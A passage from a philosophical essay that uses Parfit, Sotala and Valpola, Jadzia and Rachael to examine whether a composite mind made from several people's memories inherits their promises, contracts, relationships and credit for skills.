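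Receiving a promise is different from making one, because anyone can promise to help a third party. If Cleo's brother once promised to help her and all her later selves, the composite might claim to be one of them. He could fairly reply that he meant Cleo as she grew older, not a new mind made partly from her memories.

A composite also can't release people from promises they made to its donors. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit great estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age he changes his mind and tells her she is free of the promise. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that only the young man she married could release her, and that he no longer exists. Suppose Cleo's husband promised her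 that he would never sell her piano. If even the Russian may be unable to release his wife from a promise made to his younger self, a mind with a third of Cleo's memories surely can't release her husband from his promise to her.

Parfit says it perhaps makes sense to think we inherit our parents' commitments, but it may make no sense to think we deserve punishment for all their crimes. Jadzia treats Curzon's promise much like an inherited commitment. He had promised to protect the general's reputation, although the general was the real traitor, and she would rather die than break that promise. The composite could likewise decide to look after Ann's nephew, as a daughter might finish something her mother had begun. That would be kind, but if the composite declined, nobody could accuse it of breaking its word.

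### Contracts before and after a merger

Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind must keep the contracts that its original minds signed, and what happens to a contract it signs itself if it later splits. Company law suggests an answer to the first question. When two companies merge, the resulting company normally takes over the property, debts and contracts of both. A merged mind that keeps Ann's and Ben's savings should likewise pay their creditors. Employment contracts would be more awkward, because if Ann had agreed to work only for her hospital and Ben only for his building firm, the merged mind couldn't keep both agreements.

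If a merged mind borrows $30,000 and then splits, the lender should be able to demand the full amount from either half, but collect it only once. Couples who sign for a loan together often accept the same terms. If each half owed only $15,000, the merged mind could give all the money to one of them, and the lender would lose the $15,000 owed by the other.

Sotala and Valpola compare these problems to dissociative identity disorder, where it isn't clear whether a contract that one personality signs binds the others. Ashburn (2023), in *Dissociated Decision-Making*, finds that legal scholars have paid little attention to this question. New York courts have traditionally asked whether someone with a mental illness could understand the deal, and they now also ask whether the person could act reasonably in relation to it. It is unclear how they would apply these tests to someone whose next personality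 may not remember signing. Saks would uphold the decision of any competent personality unless it was unconscionable.

Ashburn would go further with people who know they have the disorder, and make any contract binding if one of their personalities signs it with their legal name. Their personalities can often manage shared obligations by keeping daily logs and leaving notes for one another. The rule would also let others deal with them confidently, which matters when they need a job or a flat. The same reasoning applies to a composite that knows what it is and signs a lease, but not to a lease that Ben signed years earlier, when he and Ann had no shared life to manage.

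### What Cleo's husband may ask

The composite remembers falling in love with Cleo's husband and may miss him more than anyone else alive does, though he has never met it. In his 1973 essay, Parfit quotes a passage from Solzhenitsyn's novel *The First Circle* about a woman who has waited fourteen years for her imprisoned husband and realises that a stranger will come back under his name. Cleo's husband would have even more reason to see the composite as a stranger, because it also misses Ann's sister and has Ben's memories of the barn.

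Cleo's husband can go on loving her without owing that love to the composite. Parfit points out that we can love someone who is dead, or a living person's earlier self, and feel bound to be loyal to them. A full copy of Cleo would have a much better chance of winning him back than the composite would, because it would have nearly everything he loved in her. But he could still refuse the copy, since even Cleo couldn't have made him stay. If Cleo were still alive, the copy would be in love with a man who was married to her.

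He may reasonably ask the composite questions, such as where Cleo put the letters from her old teacher or whether she was frightened at the end, if the recording goes that far, but he may not ask it to wear her clothes and come home. In return, it can ask to meet him once and to hear whether the evening it remembers went the way it thinks. If he agreed to the use of Cleo's memories, he owes it at least a reply, because he helped create the longing that made it write to him.

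Ann's nephew has a different kind of claim on the composite. If he is still a child and the composite is the only adult who knows how to calm him, it should probably help, as a family friend should. That duty comes from his need and the composite's ability to help, so it would fade as other people learned to look after him.

### Whose piano playing is it?

In *Blade Runner*, Tyrell's niece may have taken the piano lessons that Rachael remembers. If so, the niece deserves the credit for those years of practice. But Rachael, not the niece, chooses to play Deckard's piano that evening, listens to herself and shapes each phrase, so the performance is her own. In the same way, a pianist's concerts are her own even if she learned everything from a teacher.

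A composite with Cleo's skill could therefore accept applause for a good performance, but it would be wrong to accept a medal for thirty years of hard work. It would also need its own nursing licence. It may be as good with patients as Ann, but the examiners tested Ann, and nobody yet knows how her skill works alongside Ben's temper. Jadzia can claim her degrees because she earned them before she was joined.

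If people one day give away copies of their skills, as Sotala and Valpola suggest, Cleo's playing will be something like a family recipe. Others may use it well, but only Cleo may take credit for developing it. If the composite then practises for ten years and learns pieces that Cleo never could, it may take credit for that progress.

The same rule has to apply to praise and blame, so if the composite isn't to blame for the match Ben struck, it can't take credit for Cleo's scales either.
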